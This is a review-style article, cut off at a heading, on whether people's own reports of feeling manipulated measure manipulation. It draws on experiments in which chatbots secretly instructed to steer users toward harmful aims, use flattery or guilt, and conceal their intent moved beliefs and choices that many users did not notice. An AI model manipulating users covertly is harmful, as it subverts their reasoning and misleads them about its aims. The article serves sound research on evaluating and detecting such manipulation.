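# Persuadees' own judgments of being manipulated as a measure of manipulation

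## What persuadees are asked, and what it is compared with

A persuadee is the person a persuader tries to influence. To find out whether a persuader manipulates people, psychologists, consumer researchers and testers of AI systems have asked the persuadees. Their answers can be compared with how far opinions moved, whether trained readers find manipulative tactics in the transcript, and whether the persuader's claims were accurate. These measures often give different results, and the main difficulty is deciding how to interpret the differences.

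In a typical experiment, reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) recruited people who wanted advice from a chatbot on topics such as whether to trust companies with personal data. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer each person towards a harmful aim related to the topic, and a list of 17 tactics it could use, including flattery and appeals to authority. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a statement from 0 to 100, for instance that companies generally act in users' best interests. Among the 250 who received no warning, the average rating rose from about 37 to about 53, moving 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim. The same people were also asked whether they trusted the chatbot to have had good intentions, and their average answer was 5.02 out of 7.

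It is unclear whether the chatbot manipulated a participant who matches those averages. The researchers know that it tried to, because they wrote its instructions, but she thinks it meant well. Someone else reading the transcript might judge it either way. When two of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The participant would probably also revise her own answer if someone told her the chatbot's aim. After Smith and colleagues revealed the hidden aim, the average rating of the advice as biased rose from 4.30 to 5.28 out of 7, and the average intention to act on it fell from 4.24 to 3.63.

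### Persuasion, manipulation and the evidence for each

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" broadly, to mean any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence and leaves the person to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses, exploits or misleads the person's reasoning.

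That last sentence is a working definition, and philosophers dispute its boundaries. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) adopt a stricter definition from the philosopher Daniel Susser and his co-authors, which also requires manipulation to be intentional and covert, though they note that Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples to the covertness requirement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) surveys the proposed definitions and reports that they rely on four concepts (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), with no consensus on how to combine them. The line is even harder to draw in real conversations, where a doctor can cite sound evidence for a vaccine and frighten the patient at the same time.

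Attitude change is the difference between a person's ratings before and after the influence, compared with the same difference in a control group. Smith and colleagues had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, so their 15.3 points include any effect of an ordinary conversation on the topic. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 233 people that did include a neutral agent. In scenarios about emotional problems, people who consulted an agent with a hidden aim switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases, against 12.8 per cent with the neutral agent. Yet 86.4 per cent found the manipulative agent helpful, and 87.1 per cent the neutral one. An agent can be both helpful and manipulative, and the researchers did not ask directly about ulterior motives, but a typical user survey would have shown almost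 no difference between the two agents.

In a coder judgment, a trained rater or a second AI model reads the message or transcript and marks manipulative tactics. Debriefing means telling participants after an experiment what the researchers did to them and why. It began as an ethical duty towards people whom researchers had deceived, but it also lets researchers ask participants again whether they were manipulated.

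How manipulation is measured matters in practice to companies that build AI systems. Google DeepMind published manipulation results with the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, and Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related concepts in their public documentation. A test that counted every change of mind as manipulation would penalise a chatbot for correcting a mistake. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because fair arguments and manipulative cues may both have contributed to the change. Distinguishing manipulation from fair persuasion therefore requires information other than the size of the change, and the person who had the conversation is an obvious source.

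### Three versions of the persuadee criterion

Asking the witness can mean three different procedures.

The simplest method is to ask persuadees before revealing anything, which yields an *uninformed feeling*. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) asked 1,035 people who had just talked to a chatbot how manipulative they thought their conversational partner was, from 1 to 7. Researchers call this rating perceived manipulation. The question defined manipulative as having a hidden incentive and pushing the person towards it, so someone whom a chatbot had openly bullied should give a low score.

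An *informed judgment* is one the persuadee makes after learning the tactics and the aim. Smith and colleagues collected such judgments after their reveal, but they repeated only the questions about the advice and did not ask again about good intentions. Shen and colleagues asked after their reveal whether the hidden incentive was morally wrong. Persuadees may judge the aim differently from how they were treated. For example, a person may see nothing wrong with selling a useful service and still resent the way a chatbot sold it to her.

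The remaining procedure measures *behaviour under disclosure* rather than opinion. Researchers disclose the tactics before or while the persuader uses them, and observe whether the persuadee is still influenced. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, another 238 participants talked to the same chatbot through an interface that, from the chatbot's third reply onwards, flagged manipulative messages and let participants look up the tactic and hidden incentive behind each. Their ratings changed by 3.3 points. The procedure is related to the publicity principle in philosophy, which holds that influence is legitimate only if the persuader could practise it openly.

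One person can give three different answers. She may notice nothing during a conversation and object strongly when she learns what happened, yet the arguments may have been good enough that she would have changed her mind just as much had she known from the start. Or she may resist a disclosed message because any attempt to push her is irritating, though on reflection she would have had no complaint about it. A smoker who knows that a campaign is meant to frighten her may still be frightened, quit, and be grateful.

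### The argument for asking the persuadee

A persuadee is an interested party with a limited view of events, so it needs some argument to show that her verdict should carry special weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Manipulation wrongs the person at whom it is directed.
2. That person has special authority over which influences on her own thinking she accepts.
3. Her reports reveal her verdict on the influence.

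If all three hold, her reports are evidence, perhaps the best there is, of whether the persuader manipulated her.

The claim about wronging depends on what counts as the harm. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the subverting of a person's deliberation, from outcome harm, the bad belief or decision that may follow. On their account, manipulation always does process harm, even when the attempt fails. By their reading, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act mainly addresses outcomes. It prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Outcome harm can often be established without the person's testimony. For example, financial records can show how much a client lost to a deceptive investment pitch. But if the pitch wrongs even a client who made a profit, that client's own complaint becomes relevant.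 Studies of regret and endorsement test this premise, since they can show whether people object to the tactics when they are content with the result.

The claim about authority rests on consent. Shen and colleagues, following Susser and his co-authors, describe manipulation as the pursuit of a hidden aim to which the user never consented and which she has no grounds for suspecting. Nobody else can consent for her. But the criterion needs more than the authority to accept or refuse. A patient decides whether the surgeon may operate, but that doesn't tell her whether the surgeon nicked an artery. Similarly, a persuadee can decide whether she accepts an influence and still be wrong about whether it bypassed her reasoning. She can also knowingly accept manipulation, as when she begs her friends to scare her out of a bad habit. The relevant evidence is whether people's verdicts depend on how the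 persuader treated them or only on whether they agree with the conclusion. Someone who calls a tactic fair when her own side uses it and manipulative when the other side does is not making the kind of judgment the argument relies on.

Of the three claims, the one about reports is the most open to objection. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition of covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of the specific ways in which an AI system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. If manipulation is covert in this sense, a persuadee's uninformed feeling will be least informative when the manipulation has worked best. An informed judgment avoids that objection, but the researcher now supplies the facts and the vocabulary, so the persuadee may be judging the researcher's account of the conversation as much as the conversation itself. Behaviour under disclosure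 does not depend on vocabulary, but a person who does not change her mind has shown resistance without necessarily judging that she was manipulated. Most of the empirical work bears on the claim about reports. It includes comparisons of persuadees' ratings with attitude change and with coders' judgments, studies of whether people notice influence and remember their former opinions, and research on fraud victims who do not say they were defrauded.

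### The missing answer key

Testing whether reports are accurate would be easy if researchers knew, for each person, whether the tactics had moved her. They cannot know this, and better instruments would not help. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the reason its standard form. Let *Y*<sub>t</sub>(*u*) be the rating that person *u* would give after talking to the manipulative chatbot, and *Y*<sub>c</sub>(*u*) the rating the same person would give after talking to a neutral one. The effect of the manipulation on that person is

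*Y*<sub>t</sub>(*u*) − *Y*<sub>c</sub>(*u*).

She has only one of the two conversations, so only one of the two ratings exists. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Her rating from before the conversation is a poor substitute for the missing one, because using it assumes that her rating would otherwise have stayed the same. An honest conversation, or ten minutes' thought, might have changed it too.

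Randomly assigning people to chatbots avoids the problem for groups. The average rating in each group estimates what everyone's average would have been under that condition, and the difference between the groups estimates the average effect, *E*(*Y*<sub>t</sub>) − *E*(*Y*<sub>c</sub>). For the emotional scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, the difference is 42.3 − 12.8, or 29.5 percentage points. If the manipulative agent never prevented a harmful switch that the neutral agent would have allowed, about 13 of every 42 harmful switches would have happened anyway, but it is impossible to tell from the data which 13.

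A question such as "did the conversation change your mind?" asks people for a quantity that no one can look up. Graham and Coppock (2021) studied survey questions of this type in *Asking About Attitude Change* and could check the answers only against average effects from randomised experiments. They regard even their own improved question as a measure of what people believe about the effect on them. They also quote a review by Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty, which concluded that people overlook real changes in their attitudes and also report changes that did not occur.

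An invented example shows the problem with having no answer key to check people's judgments against. Ten people talk to a manipulative chatbot and then say whether it manipulated them. An all-knowing observer also records whether the chatbot's tactics influenced each person.

| | Reported manipulation | Did not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved by the tactics | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Not moved by the tactics | 1 | 3 | 4 |
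| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

As a test for successful manipulation, the reports produce four false negatives and one false positive. Four of the six people whom the tactics moved reported nothing, and one of the four who did not move reported manipulation.

A real researcher has only the totals. She can count the three reports and, with a control group, estimate that the tactics moved about six people, but she cannot fill in the four cells. The totals would be the same whether all three reports came from people who had moved (three false negatives and no false positives) or none did (six false negatives and three false positives). Researchers can narrow the range, for example by checking whether people who report manipulation also shifted more on average, but that result still describes groups rather than individuals.

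Experimenters do know, for each participant, whether the chatbot was instructed to manipulate, because they gave the instructions. A person in the table's false-positive cell may have noticed the flattery, discounted it and kept her opinion. Her report is then wrong about the effect but right about the attempt. If she was asked whether the chatbot was manipulative, a researcher who grades answers by whether opinions changed will mark her correct answer wrong.

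## Questionnaires that measure feeling manipulated

The wording of a question largely determines whether people report an attempt to manipulate them, its effect or their own feelings. Marketing researchers have used questionnaires to measure whether people feel manipulated since the 1990s. In most of them, respondents read several statements, called items, and rate how much they agree with each, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researcher then averages the ratings into a score.

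### From answers to a score

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. They then rated their agreement with three statements about the campaign: that its approach was acceptable (average answer 4.69), that the approach felt manipulative (3.19), and that campaigns should not operate like this (3.37). Agreement with either of the last two statements means disapproval, so the researchers reversed those answers by subtracting them from 8, which gives averages of 4.81 and 4.63. The sample's score for how acceptable the campaign was is the average of the three results, 4.71. Mixing favourable and critical statements reduces the bias from participants who agree with everything.

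Averaging makes sense only if the items measure the same thing. The usual check is a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items it is

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *S*/*T*),

where *S* is the sum of the variances of the individual items and *T* is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If the answers to different items were unrelated, *T* would equal *S* and alpha would be 0. When people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others, the totals spread out and alpha rises towards 1. For the three campaign items, *S* is about 8.4 and *T* about 17.9, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 8.4/17.9), or 0.80. Researchers commonly accept anything above 0.7.

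Alpha measures reliability, in the sense of how consistently the items go together. It doesn't establish validity, which is whether the items measure what the researcher says they do. Five questions that all ask whether an advertisement was irritating could have an excellent alpha, even if the researcher called them a scale of perceived manipulation. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the scale. For example, scores should be higher after a manipulative message than after a fair one, and they should not simply duplicate a measure of dislike.

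### Scales from marketing and reactance research

Most marketing studies of perceived manipulation measure "inferences of manipulative intent" with a six-item scale that Margaret Campbell published in 1995. She defines these as inferences that the advertiser is using "inappropriate, unfair, or manipulative means" (quoted in Berthiaume, Rajaobelina and Ricard, 2024, *Multidimensional Perception of Manipulation Scale Validation and Its Impact on Satisfaction*). On Campbell's account, viewers compare what they and the advertiser each put into an advertisement with what each gets out of it. Suppose an advertisement shows a lost puppy for half a minute before revealing that it is selling car insurance. The viewer has given her attention and learned almost nothing useful, while the advertiser has gained an audience. If that exchange seems unequal to her, she infers that the advertiser meant to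 manipulate her.

The items reflect this concern with fairness. In a version other researchers adapted for shop atmospheres, respondents rate whether the way the atmosphere persuades people is acceptable, whether it manipulates customers in ways they dislike, and whether the retailer's attempt at control would annoy them. They also rate whether the retailer is persuasive without being *excessively* manipulative, whether what the atmosphere shows is fair, and whether it is fair overall. A shopper who knows the smell of bread is there to make her spend but enjoys it anyway would get a low score, and so would one who never noticed the smell. Campbell's scale can therefore show that people disapprove of an influence, but a low score doesn't show whether they noticed it.

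Berthiaume and colleagues wanted to separate awareness of manipulation from its perceived effects and the emotions it causes. After interviewing 20 French and Canadian consumers and testing draft questions, they settled on 13 items in three groups. The cognitive items ask whether the merchant tried to influence the customer's choices, favoured one product or was insistent. The behavioural items ask whether the merchant got her to buy things on impulse, things she had not planned to buy or things she did not need. The affective items ask how far she felt trapped, cheated, taken advantage of, angry or manipulated. The alphas were 0.75 for the cognitive items, 0.90 for the behavioural items and 0.91 for the affective items. The high alpha for the behavioural items is unsurprising, since the five items nearly repeat one another.

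A single overall score poorly described the answers of the 225 Canadian consumers in the final test. The behavioural and affective scores shared only about 5 per cent of their variance, so shoppers' belief that the merchant had made them overspend did little to predict whether they felt cheated. People who felt more cheated were less satisfied with their visit, but those who reported more unplanned or unnecessary buying were somewhat more satisfied, once the analysis took the other scores into account. According to the article's abstract, the cognitive items also affected satisfaction, but the results show no significant effect.

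Berthiaume and colleagues recruited only people who already felt that a merchant had tried to manipulate them (82 per cent of them had bought something anyway). Their data can distinguish stronger from weaker feelings of manipulation within that group, but cannot show whether the scale separates manipulated customers from those the merchant treated fairly.

A shorter scale comes from research on reactance, the anger and counterarguing with which people respond when they feel someone is restricting their freedom. In James Dillard and Lijiang Shen's four-item version (2005), respondents rate whether a message threatened their freedom to choose, tried to make a decision for them, tried to manipulate them or tried to pressure them. The scale treats manipulation as one of several forms of perceived pressure, so a poster that openly orders smokers to quit could score high and a well-disguised sales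 pitch could score low.

### Single questions in AI studies

Experiments with AI systems often use one question instead of a scale. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants how far they agreed that their conversation partner had tried to manipulate them, and the average answer was 2.80 out of 7. The same participants averaged 4.87 when asked whether the partner was trying to influence their opinion on the policy, and 1.85 when asked whether they felt deceived. These averages include people who had read the chatbot's instructions beforehand. A report could accurately say that most participants recognised an attempt to influence them, or that few felt deceived, but the two statements, read separately, would give very different impressions of the chatbot.

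Shen and colleagues defined manipulation in their question as a push towards a hidden incentive, which makes the answers easier to compare. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave no definition, so each participant used their own. Akbulut and colleagues avoided the word "manipulation" in their questions about the experience. Participants instead rated, on a five-point scale, whether the chatbot had offered a balanced and objective perspective and whether its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. Such questions are less accusatory, but they can count honest persuasion as manipulation and can also miss real manipulation. An honest advocate for one side should score badly on the question about balance, and a flatterer with a hidden aim may score well on the question about priorities.

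Researchers also can't calculate Cronbach's alpha for a single item, so they have no internal check on how much of an answer is noise. Averaging over hundreds of people reduces random error, such as careless clicking, but it doesn't help if many of them understood the question differently from the researcher. A vague suspicion is also hard to express as a number from 1 to 7. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people while designing their warning interface, and one of them sensed pressure from the chatbot but could not work out where it came from.

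### What people count as manipulative

If respondents use their own definitions of manipulation, their ratings depend on those definitions. In *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Dekker (2024) investigated what predicts a judgment of manipulation. One hundred Dutch participants read about a fictitious campaign that encouraged owners of solar panels to run their appliances when the sun was shining, with a poster asking people to do their laundry "like your neighbours". Participants rated how far the campaign's makers intended to manipulate people. They also rated four features that philosophers have proposed as marks of manipulation, namely bypassing reason, covertness, trickery and indifference, which means not caring whether people learn the reasons for doing what the persuader wants.

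The thesis concludes that bypassing reason and indifference both predict perceived manipulation. Its statistics support only bypassing reason, and only weakly (*p* = .043, just under the conventional threshold of .05). Indifference missed that threshold (*p* = .071), and its simple correlation with perceived manipulation was −0.09, close to zero and in the wrong direction. In a direct test, some participants read that the campaign explained its reasons and others read that it did not. The second group found the campaign more indifferent, but not significantly more manipulative.

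Trickery and covertness were not significant predictors either, although the trickery items had the highest alpha of the four groups (0.87). Yet when Dekker asked participants what manipulation meant to them, 19 described bypassing reason, 18 described trickery, 9 described something hidden, and nobody mentioned indifference. The statistical result is weak evidence that trickery and covertness don't matter. Each correlated weakly with perceived manipulation on its own (0.21 and 0.22, against 0.42 for bypassing reason), and both overlapped so much with bypassing reason that 100 participants were probably too few to separate them. The text had also told everyone that the campaign exploited people's tendency to copy their neighbours, which left little for them to find covert.

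In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked 164 people in the UK to imagine that someone was trying to talk them into something they were reluctant to do, such as handing over money or stealing from an employer. Participants placed each of 40 techniques on a scale from persuasion (1) through manipulation (4) to coercion (7). They also rated how harmful each technique was and how well it would hide the speaker's intentions.

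| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harm (1–7) | Hidden intentions (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting logical reasons | 1.92 | 2.27 | 3.54 |
| Using humour | 2.81 | 2.22 | 4.75 |
| Being friendly and helpful | 2.96 | 2.11 | 5.06 |
| Treating the person as if she had already agreed to behave as desired | 3.94 | 3.42 | 4.10 |
| Persistence | 4.17 | 4.02 | 2.34 |
| Making the person feel guilty | 4.49 | 4.56 | 3.13 |
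| Threats | 6.60 | 6.17 | 1.71 |

Muir and colleagues used a statistical analysis to sort the ratings into two clusters, which they named "persuasion" and "manipulative-coercive". In the persuasion cluster, harm was low (2.22) and intentions were fairly well hidden (4.12). In the manipulative-coercive cluster, harm was higher (4.89) and intentions were more obvious (2.53). They had predicted the opposite for hiddenness, because many philosophers hold that persuaders are open about their aims and that manipulation works by concealing them.

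Part of the conflict comes from the design of the study. The manipulative-coercive cluster includes threats, intimidation and forcefulness, which philosophers would call coercion and expect to be obvious. Ratings for hidden intentions vary widely among the techniques that participants placed closest to manipulation, as the table shows. An average near 4 does not prove that participants agreed a technique was manipulation, since some could have called it persuasion and others coercion. The imagined scene probably contributed too. Participants knew that the friendly person wanted something from them, so the friendliness in that story was a disguise, but in an ordinary conversation they might have thought it was sincere.

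The conflict also has a more basic cause: a philosopher who describes a case of manipulation can include facts that the victim does not know, while the victim has to judge by what she can observe. Nagging is easier to observe than flattery that she believes is sincere. People understand this in the abstract. A 28-year-old whom Berthiaume and colleagues interviewed pointed out that people do not immediately notice when someone manipulates them: "You think that your decision is your own." Yet a respondent who thinks this has no reason to report manipulation on a questionnaire.

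People are likely to feel more manipulated by pressure than by charm, so a chatbot that pesters its users could be rated more manipulative than one that flatters them into the same decision. When Smith and colleagues tested an early version of their manipulative chatbot, it was often so blatant that people recognised its intent without help, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. If users had then rated the new version as less manipulative, that might have been because its manipulation was better hidden.

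### Seeing manipulation that isn't there

Ratings can also be too high. In *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, Khon, Johnson and Hang report five studies in which 1,333 participants read descriptions of valid and dubious marketing tactics and judged how common or how effective they were. Participants with a stronger motivation to make sense of their surroundings believed more in the valid tactics, but also in the dubious ones. The result for dubious tactics is clear in the pooled data, though it was statistically significant in only two of the six separate analyses.

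Ability had a different effect from motivation. Participants who were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, or at solving abstract visual puzzles, believed less in the dubious tactics and about as much in the valid ones as other participants did. So someone who is eager to find hidden causes but not very good at it may report manipulation where there was none.

Judging a tactic on paper is different from feeling manipulated in a conversation, but suspicious people presumably bring some of their suspicion into the conversation. Muir and colleagues found a related pattern when they measured how much people generally resist being told what to do. The highest-scoring tenth of participants rated the techniques as slightly more harmful and more covert than the lowest-scoring tenth did, but the comparison involved only 37 people.

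Randomly assigning people to a manipulative or an honest chatbot partly solves the problem of suspicious participants, because they should raise both groups' averages by a similar amount. The difference between the averages can show how far the manipulative chatbot raised the ratings. An average of 3 out of 7 is much harder to interpret in a study with no honest chatbot. Even in a randomised study, an individual answer of 6 may come from someone the chatbot bullied or from someone who distrusts every chatbot.

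### Perceived and actual persuasiveness

Designers of health and safety campaigns similarly want to know which messages change behaviour, but often ask people how persuasive the messages seem. *Can I Influence You?* (Thomas, Masthoff and Oren, 2019) gives reasons for this. Measuring the effect of advice on healthy eating may require participants to keep food diaries, which are tedious and often unreliable. Outside influences can obscure a message's effect, as when bad weather keeps people from cycling. In some settings, such as schools, it may also be unfair to withhold a promising message from a control group.

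Thomas and colleagues collected 60 items from earlier studies, one of which had people rate how manipulative and pushy a communicator was. They reduced these to nine, which cover whether a message would change the respondent's own behaviour or attitude, whether it was accurate and trustworthy, and whether it could influence people. They developed the scale on 249 ratings of messages about healthy eating and tested it on 573 ratings of messages about email security. Neither study checked whether anyone ate better or handled email more safely, so they showed that the items form a coherent scale but not that high scores predict changes in behaviour.

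Muir and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived and actual persuasiveness. Such a correlation can mislead anyone who has to choose between messages. Suppose two people each read two anti-smoking messages. One is already thinking of quitting, finds both messages persuasive and becomes more determined after each. The other enjoys smoking, finds both unconvincing and does not change. Perceived and actual persuasiveness would be strongly correlated, but the ratings would not show which message worked better. When Daniel O'Keefe reviewed studies of competing messages in 2018, he found that choosing the message with the higher ratings was little better than choosing at random.

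Even if users who give higher manipulation ratings also change their minds more, that correlation could arise from differences between users. It doesn't show that a developer can use the ratings to identify the more manipulative of two chatbots. To test that, researchers have to compare the chatbots' average ratings with some other measure of what each one did.

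## How ratings compare with attitude change, coders and accuracy

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared what shoppers reported about a chatbot with what it got them to choose. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to each pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Their software secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were on average no better than the others, and a reader unaffected by the promotion would have picked one about 20 per cent of the time.

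One group used a search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the "chat placement" group, the chatbot also showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In the "chat persuasion" group, it was told to promote them strongly and never admit it. Two weeks later, the researchers tested two variants of the persuasive chatbot on new participants. One came with an advance warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. The other was told to keep users from suspecting anything.

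Afterwards participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations, and those who said yes picked out the books they thought the bias favoured. Participants could also give up the book for a dollar. After a debriefing revealed which books were sponsored, they chose between the book and the dollar again.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Kept the book, before debriefing | Kept the book, after debriefing |
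|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat persuasion, intent concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Compared with chat placement, persuasion raised the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 points and the share who noticed bias by 11.7 points. On average, 80 per cent of the books named by participants who noticed bias were sponsored, so they were usually right about which books were promoted. Asking only about satisfaction would not have exposed the persuasion, because the ratings were nearly the same for both chatbots. Participants rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral and the persuasive chatbot, and their confidence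 that the book suited them at 3.84 with the neutral one and 3.79 with the persuasive one.

The warning and label raised noticing by another 17.6 points, but sponsored choices fell by only 5.7 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Three in five people who saw the labels still said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the way the chatbot argued. Shoppers may instead have expected promotion, because the instructions mentioned it, and so not considered it biased. Disclosure had a larger effect in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, whose warnings covered individual messages.

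When the chatbot hid its intent, fewer people chose a sponsored book and fewer noticed bias. The share choosing a sponsored book was still 13.8 percentage points higher than with chat placement, but the share noticing bias was not significantly higher. A tester who relied on noticing would have ranked the two undisclosed persuaders correctly, because the blunter one persuaded more people and was noticed more often. But she would also have concluded that the concealed one was about as harmless as a chatbot with no instructions to persuade.

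People chose between the book they had picked and a dollar, which shows how much they valued the book. Before the debriefing, about a third kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. People whom the chatbot had steered therefore seemed to value their books as much as others did. After the debriefing, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points in chat placement and by a non-significant 1.2 points in search. In the main persuasion group, 26 people switched from the book to the dollar and 5 switched from the dollar to the book.

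The 5-point fall looks small partly because most participants had already taken the dollar and had no book left to reject. About one in six of those who had kept their book (26 people) changed their minds. Someone might also resent the sales pitch and still want to read the book. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, although they already knew which books were sponsored. They may have been reacting to the debriefing's description of the experiment as a study of AI manipulation, as well as to the facts.

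### How many people were moved without noticing

As in the invented example of ten people, these totals don't show whether the people who noticed the bias were the ones who followed it, but two subtractions give the minimum number who did both.

Say that the chatbot "moved" a participant if she chose a sponsored book but would have chosen another one under chat placement. Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, about 26.8 per cent of the persuasion group would have chosen a sponsored book under chat placement. Even if all of them did so under persuasion too, the rest of the 61.2 per cent must have moved:

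share moved ≥ 61.2 − 26.8 = 34.4 per cent.

Only 22.3 per cent noticed any bias. Even if the chatbot moved every one of them,

share moved without noticing ≥ 34.4 − 22.3 = 12.1 per cent.

At least 35 per cent of those whom the chatbot moved, or about 49 of the 404 people in the group, did not notice the bias. The true figure is probably higher, because this minimum assumes that everyone who noticed the bias followed it anyway. If noticing were unrelated to being moved, about 27 per cent of all participants would have moved without noticing, and more would have done so if noticing helped people resist.

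The calculation doesn't assume that the chatbot pushed everyone in the same direction. If its enthusiasm put some people off sponsored books, it must have won over more than 34.4 per cent to produce the same total. The result also holds after allowing for sampling error, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12.1 runs, at its widest, from about 3 to 21.

The weakest assumption is that "no" means a person did not notice. A shopper may recognise a sales pitch, think it normal for a shop and answer that she saw no bias. The minimum would fall to zero only if about one participant in eight had been moved, known about the pitch and still said no. The minimum could also be too low, because some of the people who said yes named books that were not sponsored and may have noticed nothing. Being moved in this sense does not necessarily mean being harmed, since a sponsored book could be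 just as enjoyable as the one it displaced.

For the concealed chatbot the same subtraction gives 13.8 − 14.6, or −0.8, and for the labelled one 28.6 − 39.9, or −11.3 (both effects calculated before rounding). A share of people cannot be negative, so these results are consistent with everyone whom the concealed chatbot moved having noticed the bias, or with none of them having noticed it. The comparison is also less secure, because these participants took part two weeks later and the researchers did not assign them at random alongside the chat-placement group. The bound fails for the concealed chatbot, the case that matters most for hidden influence, because concealment reduced sponsored choices by 20.5 points but noticing by only 7.7.

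### Counting tactics

Coders can see things that a persuadee misses, but the number of tactics they count may have little to do with the size of the effect. Akbulut and colleagues tested this with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, who either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with a chatbot or read one-sided information cards. Some chatbots had a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative cues. Others had the same goal, but their instructions did not mention the cues and forbade them to deceive the participant or make things up.

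In the policy conversations, an AI judge searched each reply for eight cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbots with explicit instructions and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the others. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions or got them to sign a petition, and both did so more often than the cards. On the other topics, the chatbots with explicit instructions strengthened more beliefs about investments and reversed more preferences between supplements, but the judge did not count cues in those conversations.

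Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other people or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These correlations don't show that appeals to guilt caused resistance, because a chatbot may use them when a participant is already resisting. The researchers also did not correct the correlations for the number of comparisons they made.

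Sabour and colleagues obtained a similar result and also recorded what participants noticed. Besides the neutral and manipulative agents, they tested a manipulative agent with a list of established psychological strategies, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency. In scenarios about purchases, people switched to a harmful option in 59.6 per cent of cases with the strategies and 61.4 per cent without them, against 28.3 per cent with the neutral agent. (The article's abstract gives slightly different figures, 62.3 per cent for the manipulative agent without strategies and 35.8 per cent for the neutral one.)

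Although the strategies did not increase harmful switches, more participants mentioned signs of hidden motives in their comments: 28.9 per cent with the strategies, 13.2 per cent without them and none with the neutral agent. The share who found the agent helpful was 97.5 per cent for the neutral agent, 86.8 per cent for the manipulative one and 78.9 per cent for the one with strategies. Participants seem to have reacted to the tactics they could see and not to how far the agent had moved them. But with 233 people in six groups, the difference in comments between the two manipulative agents is about 11 people against 5, which could easily be chance. In the emotional scenarios, the shares mentioning signs of hidden motives were 9.7 and 8.1 per cent for the manipulative agents and 2.5 per cent for the neutral agent, and did not differ significantly.

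Shen and colleagues report the opposite case, in which similar tactics have different effects. They gave all their manipulative chatbots the same instructions for covert persuasion and the same set of tactics, but gave some a harmful aim and others a benign one. For instance, the harmful version would encourage a lonely user to rely on the chatbot, while the benign version would encourage her to seek support from other people. The chatbots with harmful aims moved beliefs by about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction. Those with benign aims moved them by −2.8 points when they gave generic advice and −0.4 when they tailored it to the user, neither distinguishable from zero.

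Two trained annotators rated 17 of the conversations, a very small sample. Their manipulation scores separated the manipulative chatbots from the neutral ones almost perfectly, whatever the chatbot's aim. Shen and colleagues think that people already agreed with many of the benign messages, so their attitudes had little room to change. The annotators correctly recognised that the chatbot was trying to manipulate someone, even when that person's attitude could hardly change.

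Shen and colleagues applied existing methods for detecting manipulation to their conversations, but none of the results correlated well with how far beliefs had moved. This is partly because tactics are hard to label. The two annotators gave the same label to only 55 per cent of 98 chatbot messages. AI models did better when asked to read the conversation and predict the participant's final rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46. Some of that success may come from the starting rating, which the models also received, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most 5 points.

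Participants in this experiment also rated how manipulative the chatbot had been. A perceptive participant should have given a benign chatbot a high rating too, since it also had a hidden incentive. The article reports no results for that question, although persuadees' ratings could have been compared directly with coders' judgments and attitude change in the same conversations.

### When tactics do predict the effect

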